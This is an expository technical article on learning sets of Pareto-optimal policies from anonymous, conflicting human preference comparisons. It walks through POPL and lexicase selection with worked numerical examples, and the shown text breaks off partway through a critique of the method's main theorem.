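# Learning a set of Pareto-optimal policies from conflicting preferences without group labels

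## Conflicting preferences with no record of who holds them

Developers often train AI systems on human comparisons, in which a person called an annotator looks at two outputs and picks the better one. Annotators may want different things, and the data usually show which output won but include no group label, meaning a record of which annotator, group or stated criterion the comparison came from. One response is to learn a set of Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a robot's controller or a language model that picks replies to prompts. The designer searches for several policies that make different trade-offs, rather than fitting one policy to everybody's comparisons, and hopes that each group of like-minded people will find a good one among them. The main worked-out method is Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL),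 which Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*.

### From comparisons to a policy

POPL modifies a standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more. For many tasks, nobody can write the reward down. It is unclear, for example, how many points a robot should get for each stage of scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by asking people to compare behaviour rather than score it.

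Christiano and colleagues' system ran three processes at the same time. The agent acted under its current policy while the system recorded its behaviour. A person compared pairs of segments (sequences of states and actions) from the recordings, shown as clips one or two seconds long. The person could choose one, call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the system discarded the pair. A neural network learned a reward function, which scores what the agent does, by fitting its scores to the choices collected so far, and the system trained the policy to maximise those scores. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of a non-expert's time was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks they tried.

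Fitting scores to choices requires an assumption about how one produces the other. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $f(\sigma)$ is the value of segment $\sigma$ to the person, the probability that they prefer $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\beta f(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\beta f(\sigma_1)} + e^{\beta f(\sigma_2)}}$$

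where $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better segment. Take values of 2 and 1, with $\beta = 1$. The probability is $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 0.73, so this person picks the first segment roughly 73 times in 100. With $\beta = 5$ the figure rises above 0.99, and with $\beta = 0$ the person is tossing a coin. Only the gap between the values counts: 102 and 101 give 0.73 again. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points gives the chance that one player beats the other.

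Training then searches for the reward function under which the recorded choices were most probable. In the example, a choice of the first segment adds a penalty of 0.31 (the negative logarithm of 0.73) to the training loss, and a choice of the second adds 1.31. The formula assumes that everyone has the same values, so it treats any choice of the lower-scoring segment as a mistake. Somebody with different values could make the same choice deliberately, and the two cases look identical in the data.

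### Two accounts of what people compare

The formula leaves open what $f$ measures when a segment has several steps. Christiano and colleagues took it to be the total reward over the segment, which the technical literature calls partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people respond instead to regret, meaning how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best ones available. Write $V^*(s)$ for the total reward one can expect from state $s$ onwards by acting as well as possible, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the same quantity if the next action is $a$ and everything after it is optimal. Then

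$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

and $f(\sigma)$ is the regret with its sign reversed. A segment made up of optimal actions has zero regret, and any mistake adds to the sum.

The total-reward and regret accounts predict different preferences even in simple cases. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, and compare two steps towards the goal with two steps away from it. Both segments total −2, so people should be indifferent between them if they judge by total reward. The regret of the good segment is 0, while that of the bad one is 4, because each wrong step loses a point and adds another step to walk back. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives these figures for a similar pair. Knox and colleagues add a more dramatic case, in which one car speeds towards a brick wall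 that it has not yet hit while another escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape loses points, so the car that is about to crash has the higher total reward.

Knox and colleagues also tested the accounts on people. They taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the costs and payoffs of driving a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid, had them compare short drives, and kept 1,812 comparisons from 50 subjects who had understood the task. On comparisons held out from fitting, the average penalty was 0.69 for coin-tossing, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret. The ordering supports regret, but the margin is modest. The typical probability assigned to the choice people made was about 0.54 under total reward and 0.57 under regret. Both accounts also led to near-optimal driving once the learner had plenty of comparisons. The study covered only one small world without chance events, and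 the subjects had just learned its reward from the experimenters.

Later work suggests that human nature does not fix which account fits people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that people's preferences moved close to either account when the experimenters displayed the relevant quantity beside each segment or trained people to attend to it. Rewording the preference question had a weaker and less consistent effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that the two accounts largely coincide in most language-model training, which treats each reply as a single step.

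Using regret can also make learning simpler. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) worked in a version of reinforcement learning that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. There, the logarithm of the probability the best policy gives an action is proportional to how good the action is relative to optimal behaviour, which is regret with its sign reversed. A segment's value is therefore the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, so a designer can fit a policy to comparisons without fitting a reward function first. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adopts the same account. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also use it whenever POPL learns policies directly. In their other experiments they learn reward functions, partly to check that the method does not depend on either view of how people compare.

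### Hidden context

Whichever account one takes, a segment's value depends on somebody's reward function, and a pooled dataset mixes many of those. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) named the general problem "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's comparisons but is not available to the model that learns from them. The annotator's identity is the obvious example. They also count the criterion an annotator applied, if designers pool data collected under different instructions, as well as inconsistency and circumstances missing from the model's input, such as the day of the week.

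Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues illustrate such conflicts with a robot that hands people objects. A right-handed person may want the object on the right and a left-handed person on the left. If the data record only which handover was preferred, the person's dominant hand is hidden context.

Suppose 70 of every 100 comparisons between the two sides come from right-handed people, who always choose the right, and 30 from left-handed people, who always choose the left. If a single reward function is fitted to these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$, the best fit scores the right side 0.85 higher than the left, because that gap predicts a 70 per cent win rate. A robot that maximises this reward hands every object to the right. The left-handed people's choices narrow the gap, exactly as 30 careless answers from right-handed people would, but don't change what the robot does.

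The fitted reward can also give its highest score to an option that is nobody's first choice. Suppose there are two more handovers, one close to the middle of the body and one in the middle but too far away. Right-handed people rank the four as right, near middle, far middle, left, and left-handed people swap the two ends. The groups are equal in size, and every pair is compared equally often. Right and left each win half of their comparisons with every other option. The near middle also wins half of its comparisons with each side, but it beats the far middle every time, so it gets the highest score, about 0.53, compared with 0 for each side and −0.53 for the far middle. The robot now hands everything over near the middle, which is everyone's second choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that a single fitted reward ranks options as a known voting rule would, and An and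 Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that designers adopt such a rule even when they mean to stay neutral.

A compromise over which side an object arrives on does little harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case with more at stake, in which a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers about topics other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college. A comparison records which answer a person preferred, but not how much it mattered to them.

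Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues write that any method which settles on one estimate of what people value must either fall short of the best for every group or treat some groups unfairly. This holds when the groups' favourites differ and nothing in the model's input reveals a person's group, but not in general. If all the groups share a favourite, one reward function can serve everyone, and a robot with a camera might be able to tell a person's group from which hand they hold out.

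### Pareto dominance and the goal

If no single policy is enough, a designer needs a way to tell which policies are worth keeping. Suppose the designer could ask both groups to score three of the handovers out of ten.

| Policy | Right-handed people | Left-handed people |
|---|---|---|
| Right side | 9 | 1 |
| Near middle | 6 | 6 |
| Far middle | 4 | 4 |

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Here, the objectives are the two groups' scores. The near middle dominates the far middle because it scores 6 rather than 4 for both groups, so there is no reason to keep the far middle. Neither of the remaining two policies dominates the other, because moving from the near middle to the right side raises right-handed people's score by three points and lowers left-handed people's score by five. Both are Pareto-optimal, meaning that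 no other candidate dominates them, and their results, (9, 1) and (6, 6), make up the Pareto front.

Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal depends on which other policies are under consideration. If we removed the near middle from the table, the far middle would become Pareto-optimal, though it would be no better than before. The near middle is Pareto-optimal even though it is no one's first choice, so a set of Pareto-optimal policies can include compromises as well as the policies that particular groups like best.

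This table needs a column for each group, but anonymous comparisons don't record which group an annotator belongs to. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead use one column for each comparison in the data. A policy passes a comparison if it ranks the two segments as the annotator did. The search filters candidate policies through the comparisons in random order and looks for those that are Pareto-optimal on this much wider table.

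They state the goal in terms of the groups all the same. The data consist of segments $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_m$ and a list of pairs $(i,j)$, each recording that some annotator preferred $\sigma_i$ to $\sigma_j$. Annotators who would rank all the segments alike form a hidden group. Let $z$ stand for the hidden context of a group, $\mathcal{Z}$ for all the contexts that occur among the annotators, and $r_z$ for the reward function of the group with context $z$. The aim is a set of policies $\Pi = \{\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n\}$ such that

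$$\text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z} \text{ there is a } \pi_z \in \Pi \text{ that is optimal under } r_z$$

The designer does not know $z$ for any comparison or the number of groups. The set can come from fitting $n$ reward functions and training a policy on each, or from fitting the policies directly in the manner of Hejna and colleagues. The set of all possible policies meets the condition as literally stated, but it is useless. In practice, a set is useful only if it is small enough, or the way of choosing from it is good enough, for somebody to find the right member.

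### Why a preference has to carry across states

An alternative to learning whole policies is to record how widely people's values vary for each state or output. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this with Distributional Preference Learning (DPL), which predicts a distribution of scores for each output instead of one score. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues object that such a record loses information when behaviour spans several states. Their argument concerns two groups and three states, and the following values illustrate it for groups of equal size.

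| | A | B | C | Path AB | Path BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In each of the states A, B and C, half the people have a value of 1 and half have a value of 0. A model that stores only these distributions cannot distinguish the three states, or the paths AB and BC. Both paths have an average total of 1, and adding the values as though they were independent across states gives both a 1/4 chance of a total of 0, a 1/2 chance of 1 and a 1/4 chance of 2. But AB gives group 1 a total of 2 and group 2 a total of 0, while BC gives both groups a total of 1.

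The missing fact is that the people who value A are the same people who value B. Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, the first version of the POPL paper, call this persistent annotator identity. In their notation, a per-state model stores $P(R \mid s)$, the probability of a value $R$ in state $s$, but the problem requires $P(R \mid s, z)$, the same probability given the group $z$. Since $z is unavailable, they propose keeping a set of complete reward functions or policies, each satisfying many mutually compatible comparisons. They explicitly assume that a large enough set will include one for every group.

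Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that per-output spreads are adequate for language models that produce one reply at a time, because a wide spread on a single reply marks it as risky. The spreads are adequate for spotting disputed replies but not for adapting to a person, which requires using that person's choice on one prompt to help predict what they will want on the next.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues intend the set for two uses. The first is adapting to a person. A new user makes a few comparisons, and the designer selects the member that best agrees with those comparisons, called the catered policy, without training anything new. In the example, a single choice of A over C would match the user to group 1's row, which also shows what they think of B. The second use is to guard against neglecting a group. A designer scores each plan under every member of the set and considers the lowest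 scores as well as the average. AB and BC have the same average, but the lowest score is 0 for AB and 1 for BC, so a cautious designer chooses BC. This protects a group only if some member of the set reflects its values. A group that the search missed is as exposed as it was under a single reward function. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that where the hidden context is a social prejudice, a policy catered to the group may reinforce it.

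## How the search for a set of policies works

POPL keeps a population of candidate policies or reward functions, copies the ones that do well on the comparisons, makes small random changes to the copies, and repeats. It chooses which candidates to copy by lexicase selection, a procedure that Lee Spector, one of POPL's authors, introduced in 2012 for evolving computer programs. Programs are evaluated on a list of test cases, and averaging a program's results can hide the fact that it alone solves a hard case. Lexicase selection therefore considers the cases one at a time. POPL treats each comparison as a test case, so a policy that suits a small group can be selected through that group's comparisons even if it fails most of the others.

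### One generation

The search begins with $p$ random candidates. A reward function passes a comparison if it gives the preferred segment the higher score. A policy passes the comparison $\sigma_i \succ \sigma_j$ if it makes the actions in the preferred segment more probable:

$$\sum_{(s,a)\in\sigma_i}\log\pi(a\mid s) \;>\; \sum_{(s,a)\in\sigma_j}\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

A tie counts as a fail, and the size of the margin makes no difference.

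To select one candidate, the algorithm puts the whole population into a pool and goes through the comparisons in random order. At each comparison it removes every candidate that fails, unless all the remaining candidates fail, in which case it skips the comparison. It stops when one candidate remains or the comparisons run out. If the comparisons run out first, it picks at random from the remaining candidates. The skip rule lets POPL handle conflicting preferences. Once every candidate in the pool ranks the right-hand handover above the left, a left-handed person's opposite choice can't remove any of them, so the earlier of two contradictory comparisons takes priority.

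The algorithm then refills the pool, reshuffles and selects again until it has made $p$ selections. Because it refills the pool each time, it can select the same candidate many times. Finally, it adds Gaussian noise (a small random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero) to each adjustable weight of each copy. The altered copies are the next generation.

```
population ← p random candidates
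repeat for N generations:
    parents ← empty list
    repeat p times:
        pool ← population                  # everyone is back in
        for each comparison, in a fresh random order:
            passing ← members of pool that pass it
            if passing is not empty:       # otherwise skip it
                pool ← passing
            if pool has one member:
                stop going through comparisons
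        add a random member of pool to parents
    population ← parents, each with fresh Gaussian noise
return population
```

The pseudocode from Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues doesn't refill the pool before each selection or move the parents into the population before adding noise. A program that followed it literally would narrow the pool to one candidate, or a few that pass the same comparisons, and then draw every later selection from those. Their text and diagram include both steps, so the omissions are probably mistakes in the write-up. *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues, 2017) gives a standard version of lexicase selection that restores the pool each time.

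Both versions of the POPL pseudocode add noise to the candidates just before returning them. The returned candidates are therefore altered copies of ones that passed the filter, and some might not pass it themselves. A designer could remove these by running selection once more without adding noise.

### A worked example

Suppose the population has four candidates and the data have four comparisons.

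| | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 | Comparison 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Candidate 2 | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Candidate 3 | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Candidate 4 | pass | fail | fail | fail |

Each comparison comes first in a quarter of shuffles. If comparison 2 comes first, only candidate 1 passes and selection ends. Likewise, only candidate 2 passes if comparison 4 comes first.

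If comparison 1 comes first, candidates 1, 3 and 4 stay in the pool. Comparison 2 would then leave only candidate 1, and comparison 3 would leave only candidate 3. None of the three candidates passes comparison 4, so the algorithm skips it. The result depends on whether comparison 2 or comparison 3 comes earlier, and both orders are equally likely. If comparison 3 comes first, candidates 2 and 3 stay, and the result depends in the same way on whether comparison 4 or comparison 1 comes earlier.

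The selection probabilities are therefore

$$P(1) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac38, \qquad P(2) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac38, \qquad P(3) = \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac14, \qquad P(4) = 0$$

La Cava and colleagues give a general formula that works in the same way. If $K_c$ is the set of comparisons that candidate $c$ would survive in the current pool, then

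$$P(c \mid \text{pool}, T) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k \in K_c} P(c \mid \text{pool}_k, \; T \setminus \{k\})$$

where $T$ is the set of comparisons still to come and $\text{pool}_k$ is what remains after filtering by comparison $k$. The recursion ends with probability 1 if $c$ is alone in the pool, or an equal share among the survivors if no comparisons are left.

Candidate 4 can't win because candidate 1 passes every comparison that candidate 4 passes, plus comparison 2. Candidate 3 passes two comparisons, no more than candidate 1 does. Other candidates pass one or the other of these two, but only candidate 3 passes both, so it receives a quarter of the selections.

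Selection is random, so a small population can lose a good candidate by chance. In this example, four selections all miss candidate 3 with probability $(3/4)^4$, or about 0.32.

Extra copies of a candidate don't raise its share. Candidates that pass exactly the same comparisons are selected or eliminated together, so 900 copies of candidate 1 would split its 3/8 between them and leave the others' chances unchanged. The shares do depend on how many comparisons each group supplies. In the earlier example, 70 comparisons came from right-handed people and 30 from left-handed people, and a single fitted reward function gave the left-handed people nothing. If the population instead has one policy for each side, the first comparison in each shuffle decides the selection, so the right-side policy gets about 70 per cent of the places in the next generation and the left-side policy gets about 30 per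 cent.

### Which candidates a selection can return

With pass/fail objectives, lexicase selection can return any candidate in the pool that no other candidate dominates, but never a dominated one. Let $S(c)$ be the set of comparisons that candidate $c$ passes. Candidate $d$ dominates $c$ if $S(d)$ contains all of $S(c)$ and at least one more comparison.

Suppose first that $d$ dominates $c$. Whenever $c$ stays in the pool after a comparison, either $c$ passed it, in which case $d$ passed too, or the algorithm skipped the comparison and removed nothing. So $d$ is in the pool for as long as $c$ is. The pool therefore holds at least two candidates while $c$ is in it, and the algorithm can't stop early. It eventually reaches a comparison that $d$ passes and $c$ fails, and removes $c$ there, so no shuffle can return $c$.

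Now suppose that no candidate dominates $c$, and that the shuffle puts the comparisons in $S(c)$ first. After those comparisons, the pool contains $c$ and any other candidates that pass them all. None of the others can pass a further comparison, since it would then dominate $c$, so every candidate left in the pool passes exactly the same comparisons as $c$. The algorithm therefore skips the rest of the shuffle and picks from the pool at random, so it may select $c$.

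An example from La Cava and colleagues is consistent with this result. They convert the scores of nine candidates on five test cases to pass or fail, then calculate each candidate's probability of selection. The three dominated candidates have a probability of zero, and the other six have probabilities between 0.13 and 0.30.

The proof doesn't establish how large the chance is. If $c$ passes $k$ of $m$ comparisons, the shuffle puts those $k$ first with probability $1/\binom{m}{k}$, which is less than one in $10^{18}$ when $k = 32$ and $m = 64$. The chance of selecting $c$ is usually far higher, because a few comparisons are often enough to isolate a candidate. Still, the algorithm may never select some candidates in practice, even though it could in principle.

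The result also holds only relative to the candidates in the pool. Without candidates 1 and 3, candidate 4 would win a third of the selections. If the noise produced a new candidate that passed comparisons 1, 2 and 3, candidates 1 and 3 would no longer be selected. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that they did not think it does much harm, because a large enough population keeps searching for better candidates each generation. This is reasonable but unproven, and in both versions they call for a study of the conditions under which the output would be Pareto-optimal among all possible policies.

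Being undominated is also easy when there are many comparisons. If candidates pass or fail each comparison by coin toss, one matches or beats another on a given comparison with probability 3/4, and on all 64 with probability $(3/4)^{64}$, or about one in 100 million. In a population of 1,000 such candidates, almost certainly none dominates any other. La Cava and colleagues note that this is why the most popular multi-objective methods, which rely on dominance, do badly with hundreds of objectives.

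Lexicase selection still makes progress because it favours candidates that pass many comparisons together. Each comparison removes about half of a random pool, so about ten comparisons reduce 1,000 candidates to one. The winner passes those ten and roughly half of the other 54, for a total of about 37 out of 64, compared with 32 for an average candidate. Later generations start from these slightly better candidates.

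### Corners and compromises

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues write that the selected candidates tend to lie at the corners of the Pareto front, which makes them diverse. They cite a proof by La Cava and colleagues that every candidate lexicase selection returns is undominated and has or ties for the best score in the population on at least one objective.

This is a strong restriction when the scores are graded. The handover example from the previous section, scored out of ten, shows this if we add a left-side policy that scores 1 with right-handed people and 9 with left-handed people. A search that used the two groups' scores as its objectives would return the right side or the left side but never the near middle, which scores 6 with both. *On the Robustness of Lexicase Selection to Contradictory Objectives* (Shahbandegan and Dolson, 2024) gives the example of somebody choosing a car by quality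 and price. Lexicase selection would offer only the most expensive car or the one with the lowest quality, although most buyers want something in between.

With pass/fail comparisons, the restriction almost disappears. Every candidate that passes a comparison ties for the best score on it, so passing one comparison is enough to meet the condition. Candidate 3 in the worked example is a compromise that shares one comparison with candidate 1 and one with candidate 2, and the search selects it a quarter of the time. POPL can keep compromises, which is useful if a designer wants one. But the theorem gives little reason to expect the set to spread towards the groups' favourites, and whether Pareto-optimality identifies groups at all is a separate question.

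Evidence from other uses of lexicase selection supports the more modest claim that it protects specialists, meaning candidates that do very well on a few objectives but badly overall. *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019) reports an experiment with evolving programs in which the candidates with the worst total error were discarded before selection. Lexicase selection produced more successful programs, and more varied ones, when fewer candidates were discarded. In POPL, first discarding candidates with low overall accuracy could likewise remove policies for small groups, since those policies will fail most of the comparisons in the data.

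### How small a group can be

A specialist has to survive many rounds of selection. If each selection picks it with probability $q$, then $p$ selections all miss it with probability $(1-q)^p$. Shahbandegan and Dolson use this to estimate its chance of lasting for $G$ generations:

$$P_{\text{survival}} = \left(1-(1-q)^{p}\right)^{G}$$

They tested the formula against an earlier experiment with 100 contradictory objectives, in which improving on any one objective lowers the scores on all the others. With a population of 512 and 50,000 generations, lexicase selection kept specialists for about 40 of the objectives. This is close to the formula's prediction that a specialist has an even chance of lasting that long when it competes with about 46 kinds. Non-dominated sorting, an older method that ranks candidates by dominance, kept specialists for about 90. In their own model, a population that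 was too small for its number of objectives stayed at its starting point however long the search ran.

The scores in those studies were graded and the objectives conflicted as much as possible, which makes them close to a worst case for POPL. The formula still gives rough estimates. Suppose the search selects a group's policy only when one of that group's comparisons comes first, and that the group supplied 5 per cent of the data. With a population of 100, the policy has a 55 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations. For a group that supplied 2 per cent, the chance is less than one in a million. With a population of 1,000, both groups' policies are nearly certain to survive. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) also found that larger populations kept more specialists, with the most at 5,000, the largest size tested.

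The estimate is optimistic in assuming that copies stay as good as their parents. POPL adds noise to every copy and keeps no originals, so a policy can also disappear because noise makes its copies worse.

Sub-sampling adds to the risk of losing a small group's policy. To save time, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues run each step of selection on a small batch of comparisons, 64 of them in the gridworld test. A group with 2 per cent of the data is missing from about 27 per cent of batches of this size. If all the selections in a generation use the same batch and the group is missing from it, its policy can survive that generation only through comparisons made by people outside the group.

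Selecting with replacement can also reduce variety. *Down-Sampled Epsilon-Lexicase Selection for Real-World Symbolic Regression Problems* (2023) describes earlier work on "hyperselection", in which one candidate fills a large share of the next generation and diversity drops. This could happen early in POPL if one candidate passes far more comparisons than the rest.

### The cost of selecting

The search takes little computation. To make one selection, the algorithm may have to look up every candidate's result on every comparison, so $p$ selections with $m$ comparisons need at most $p^2m$ look-ups. It usually needs far fewer because the pool shrinks quickly. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) reports that a single selection takes close to $p+m$ steps when the population is diverse, compared with $p \times m$ in the worst case.

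Working out the exact selection probabilities is much harder. Dolson (2023), in *Calculating lexicase selection probabilities is NP-Hard*, proved that this is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most experts doubt that one exists. Even deciding whether a candidate has any chance of being selected is this hard in general. However, her proof uses scores with more than two values. With pass/fail comparisons, the result proved above makes it easy to decide whether a candidate can be selected, by checking whether another candidate dominates it. The exact probabilities may still be hard to compute, so a designer can instead estimate how often POPL would select a particular policy by running the selection many times and counting.

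### Mistakes in the data

People sometimes mistakenly choose the option they like less. POPL treats each mistaken choice as an objective, as it does every other choice. If 5 per cent of right-handed people's choices between two handovers are mistakes, a policy that hands over on the left side gets about 5 per cent of the selections, as it would if 5 per cent of the people were left-handed.

A single wrong comparison can influence selection more than its share of the data suggests. Suppose one of 100 comparisons is wrong. Candidate A passes the 99 correct ones, while candidate B passes the wrong one and fails nine of the others. The two differ on ten comparisons, and whichever of these comes first decides between them, so B wins one selection in ten. If the model is flexible enough to fit the wrong comparison along with the 99 correct ones, a third candidate could pass all 100. That candidate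 would dominate A, and the search would never select A again, even though A matches what people want.

Strict passing also ignores how confident a candidate is. In the 2024 version of the paper, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues proposed a softer rule to allow for noise, in which a candidate's probability of passing a comparison depends on how likely the annotator's choice is under that candidate. With the Bradley-Terry formula and $\beta = 1$, a reward function that scores the annotator's choice 0.5 lower than the alternative passes 38 per cent of the time, and one that scores it 3 lower passes 5 per cent of the time.

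Under the softer rule, a dominated candidate can win by luck, so the proof above no longer applies. The scale of the scores also matters, because doubling every score changes the probabilities but not the ranking. The 2024 version mentions regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme models, as part of the rule, while the 2025 version describes only strict passing.

Another way to deal with noise is to filter by batches of cases instead of single ones. *DALex* (2024), a paper on a faster form of lexicase selection, notes that this "batch-lexicase" method improved results on noisy datasets. With anonymous comparisons, however, it would also weaken the influence of smaller groups. Suppose a group supplied 30 per cent of the data and the search used random batches of 11 comparisons, keeping the candidates that pass the most in each batch. The group would be in the majority in only 8 per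 cent of the batches. Batches of this size would almost eliminate the effect of random mistakes that occur at a rate of 5 per cent, along with the influence of any real group that supplied 5 per cent of the data.

### Why only the last layer changes

POPL doesn't alter a whole neural network. The earlier layers of a network turn an input into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer combines these into an output. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues freeze the earlier layers, which in most of their tests they train beforehand, and search over the weights of the last one. For a reward function, write $\phi(\sigma)$ for the features of a segment, added up over its steps, and $w$ for the last layer's weights. The candidate passes the comparison $\sigma_i \succ \sigma_j$ if

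$$w \cdot \left(\phi(\sigma_i) - \phi(\sigma_j)\right) > 0$$

Every candidate uses the same features, so the computer calculates the difference in brackets once and reuses it for the entire population. Testing a new candidate then takes one multiplication per feature. This makes searching with large models possible. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report that POPL takes under an hour on a single graphics processor for a reward model with seven billion parameters. Freezing the earlier layers also made for a fair comparison with their baseline, MultiCPL, which adjusts only the last layer too. MultiCPL produces many policies by running Hejna and colleagues' policy-fitting procedure many times.

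Random changes are also a poor way to search over many weights at once. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random step typically moves only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length in any particular direction. The networks in the robotics tests have about 41,000 weights, about 4,100 of them in the last layer. Even if the search changes only the last layer, a typical step moves only about 1/64 of its length in the direction that would help.

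POPL can't find a difference that the features don't contain. If the earlier layers give a right-hand and a left-hand handover the same features, the bracketed term is zero and every candidate fails every comparison between them. More generally, the set can include a group's reward function only if some weighting of the existing features reproduces it. Features learned from everyone's pooled comparisons may have lost the details that one group cares about.

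### Searching without gradients

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and adjusts all the weights together. POPL doesn't do this. Passing is all or nothing, so a very small change in the weights usually changes no result and gives gradient descent no information about how to adjust them. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues list the lack of gradients as a limitation and suggest that future work could add them to the core idea. They cite a gradient version of lexicase selection for neural networks, which two of them, Ding and Spector, published in 2022, but POPL uses the plain version.

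They also cite DALex, by Ni, Ding and Spector, which replaces the series of filters with a single weighted sum of scores, using new random weights for each selection. When scores are pass or fail, this can pick the same candidate as the filters. In the worked example, if the four comparisons have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, candidate 1 scores 12, candidate 3 scores 10, candidate 4 scores 8 and candidate 2 scores 3. Candidate 1 wins, just as it does when the filter takes the comparisons in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Each weight is larger than all the later ones put together, so later comparisons can't overturn an earlier one. Computers calculate weighted sums very fast. Less uneven weights give a result somewhere between lexicase selection and an ordinary average.

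A designer might also be able to use gradients by weighting the Bradley-Terry penalties at random and training each policy in the set on a different weighted sum. However, random weights over anonymous comparisons would still mix the groups together unless a few comparisons dominated the sum.

### Using the finished set

The simplest use of the set is catering, in which the designer counts how many of a user's comparisons each member passes and picks the member with the highest count. Only comparisons on which the members disagree help with this choice. If two members remain and the user answers such comparisons correctly 90 per cent of the time, the designer picks the right member with probability 0.9 after one answer and 0.97 by taking the majority of three.

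A few comparisons are not enough to identify which member of a large set suits a user. If a user makes ten comparisons, a member with an even chance of passing each one would pass all ten about once in 1,000 times, so a set of 1,000 such members would contain about one that matched the user perfectly by luck. In the gridworld test, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues take the ten best members for each group rather than just one.

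Catering needs comparisons that come from a single person or group. These are easy to get when one user answers several questions, but knowing that they share a source is still a kind of group label. POPL therefore needs some labels to choose a policy from the set, though it needs none to build the set. In their tests, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues know which group each comparison used for catering comes from.

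A designer who has to give everyone the same policy can look for the best compromise, the policy in the set with the highest average score across the groups. In the handover example, the near middle averages 6 and the right side averages 5. The designer can't calculate these averages without knowing how well each policy serves each group, which the anonymous comparisons don't show. In the robotics tests, the experimenters can calculate them because they wrote the groups' reward functions.

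The third option needs no labels. It is the cautious scoring from the previous section, except that the designer uses the 10th percentile, the value that a tenth of the scores fall below, instead of the lowest score. Suppose 88 of 100 reward functions give a reply a score of 1 and the other 12 give it −5. The average is 0.28, but the 10th percentile is −5, so a cautious system would avoid the reply. If only eight reward functions give it −5 and the rest give it 1, the 10th percentile rises to 1 and the eight low scores have no effect. A group's protection therefore depends on how many reward functions represent it, and the search tends to give fewer reward functions to groups with fewer comparisons.

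The scores also need a common scale. Multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change its rankings, so the search doesn't keep the members' scores comparable. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues subtract each reward function's median score on the training data. This gives the functions the same zero point but doesn't correct for differences in spread, so a member with unusually large weights can still produce the lowest scores.

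The 2024 version applies the same idea to policies, choosing in each state the action whose 10th-percentile probability across the set is highest. This can go wrong when a task takes several steps. For example, a robot may have to leave a room by one of two doors. Half the policies give the top door a probability of 0.85, the bottom door 0.05 and waiting 0.10, and the other half swap the two doors. The 10th percentile is 0.05 for each door and 0.10 for waiting, so the robot waits. If nothing changes, it waits again at the next step, although every policy in the set would almost certainly have taken it through a door within a few steps.

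## What the theory proves and where the proof fails

POPL searches for Pareto-optimal policies because Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues believe that each hidden group's best policy is among them. They state this as a theorem and give a proof in an appendix. If they are right, a designer who finds all the Pareto-optimal policies will have the best one for each group, however small, without knowing who belongs to which group. The theorem is true in some cases, but it needs conditions that the paper doesn't state.

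### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 applies to a setting without noise, in which annotators always choose the segment they prefer. The claim is that any policy that is optimal for a hidden group, meaning best in the environment under that group's own reward function, is also Pareto-optimal on the comparisons pooled from all the groups. Theorem 1 covers every possible policy, whereas the lexicase selection result in the previous section covered only the candidates in the pool.

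The proof is by contradiction:

1. Let $\pi_z^*$ be the optimal policy for group $z$. It passes every comparison that fits the group's values and fails only those that don't.
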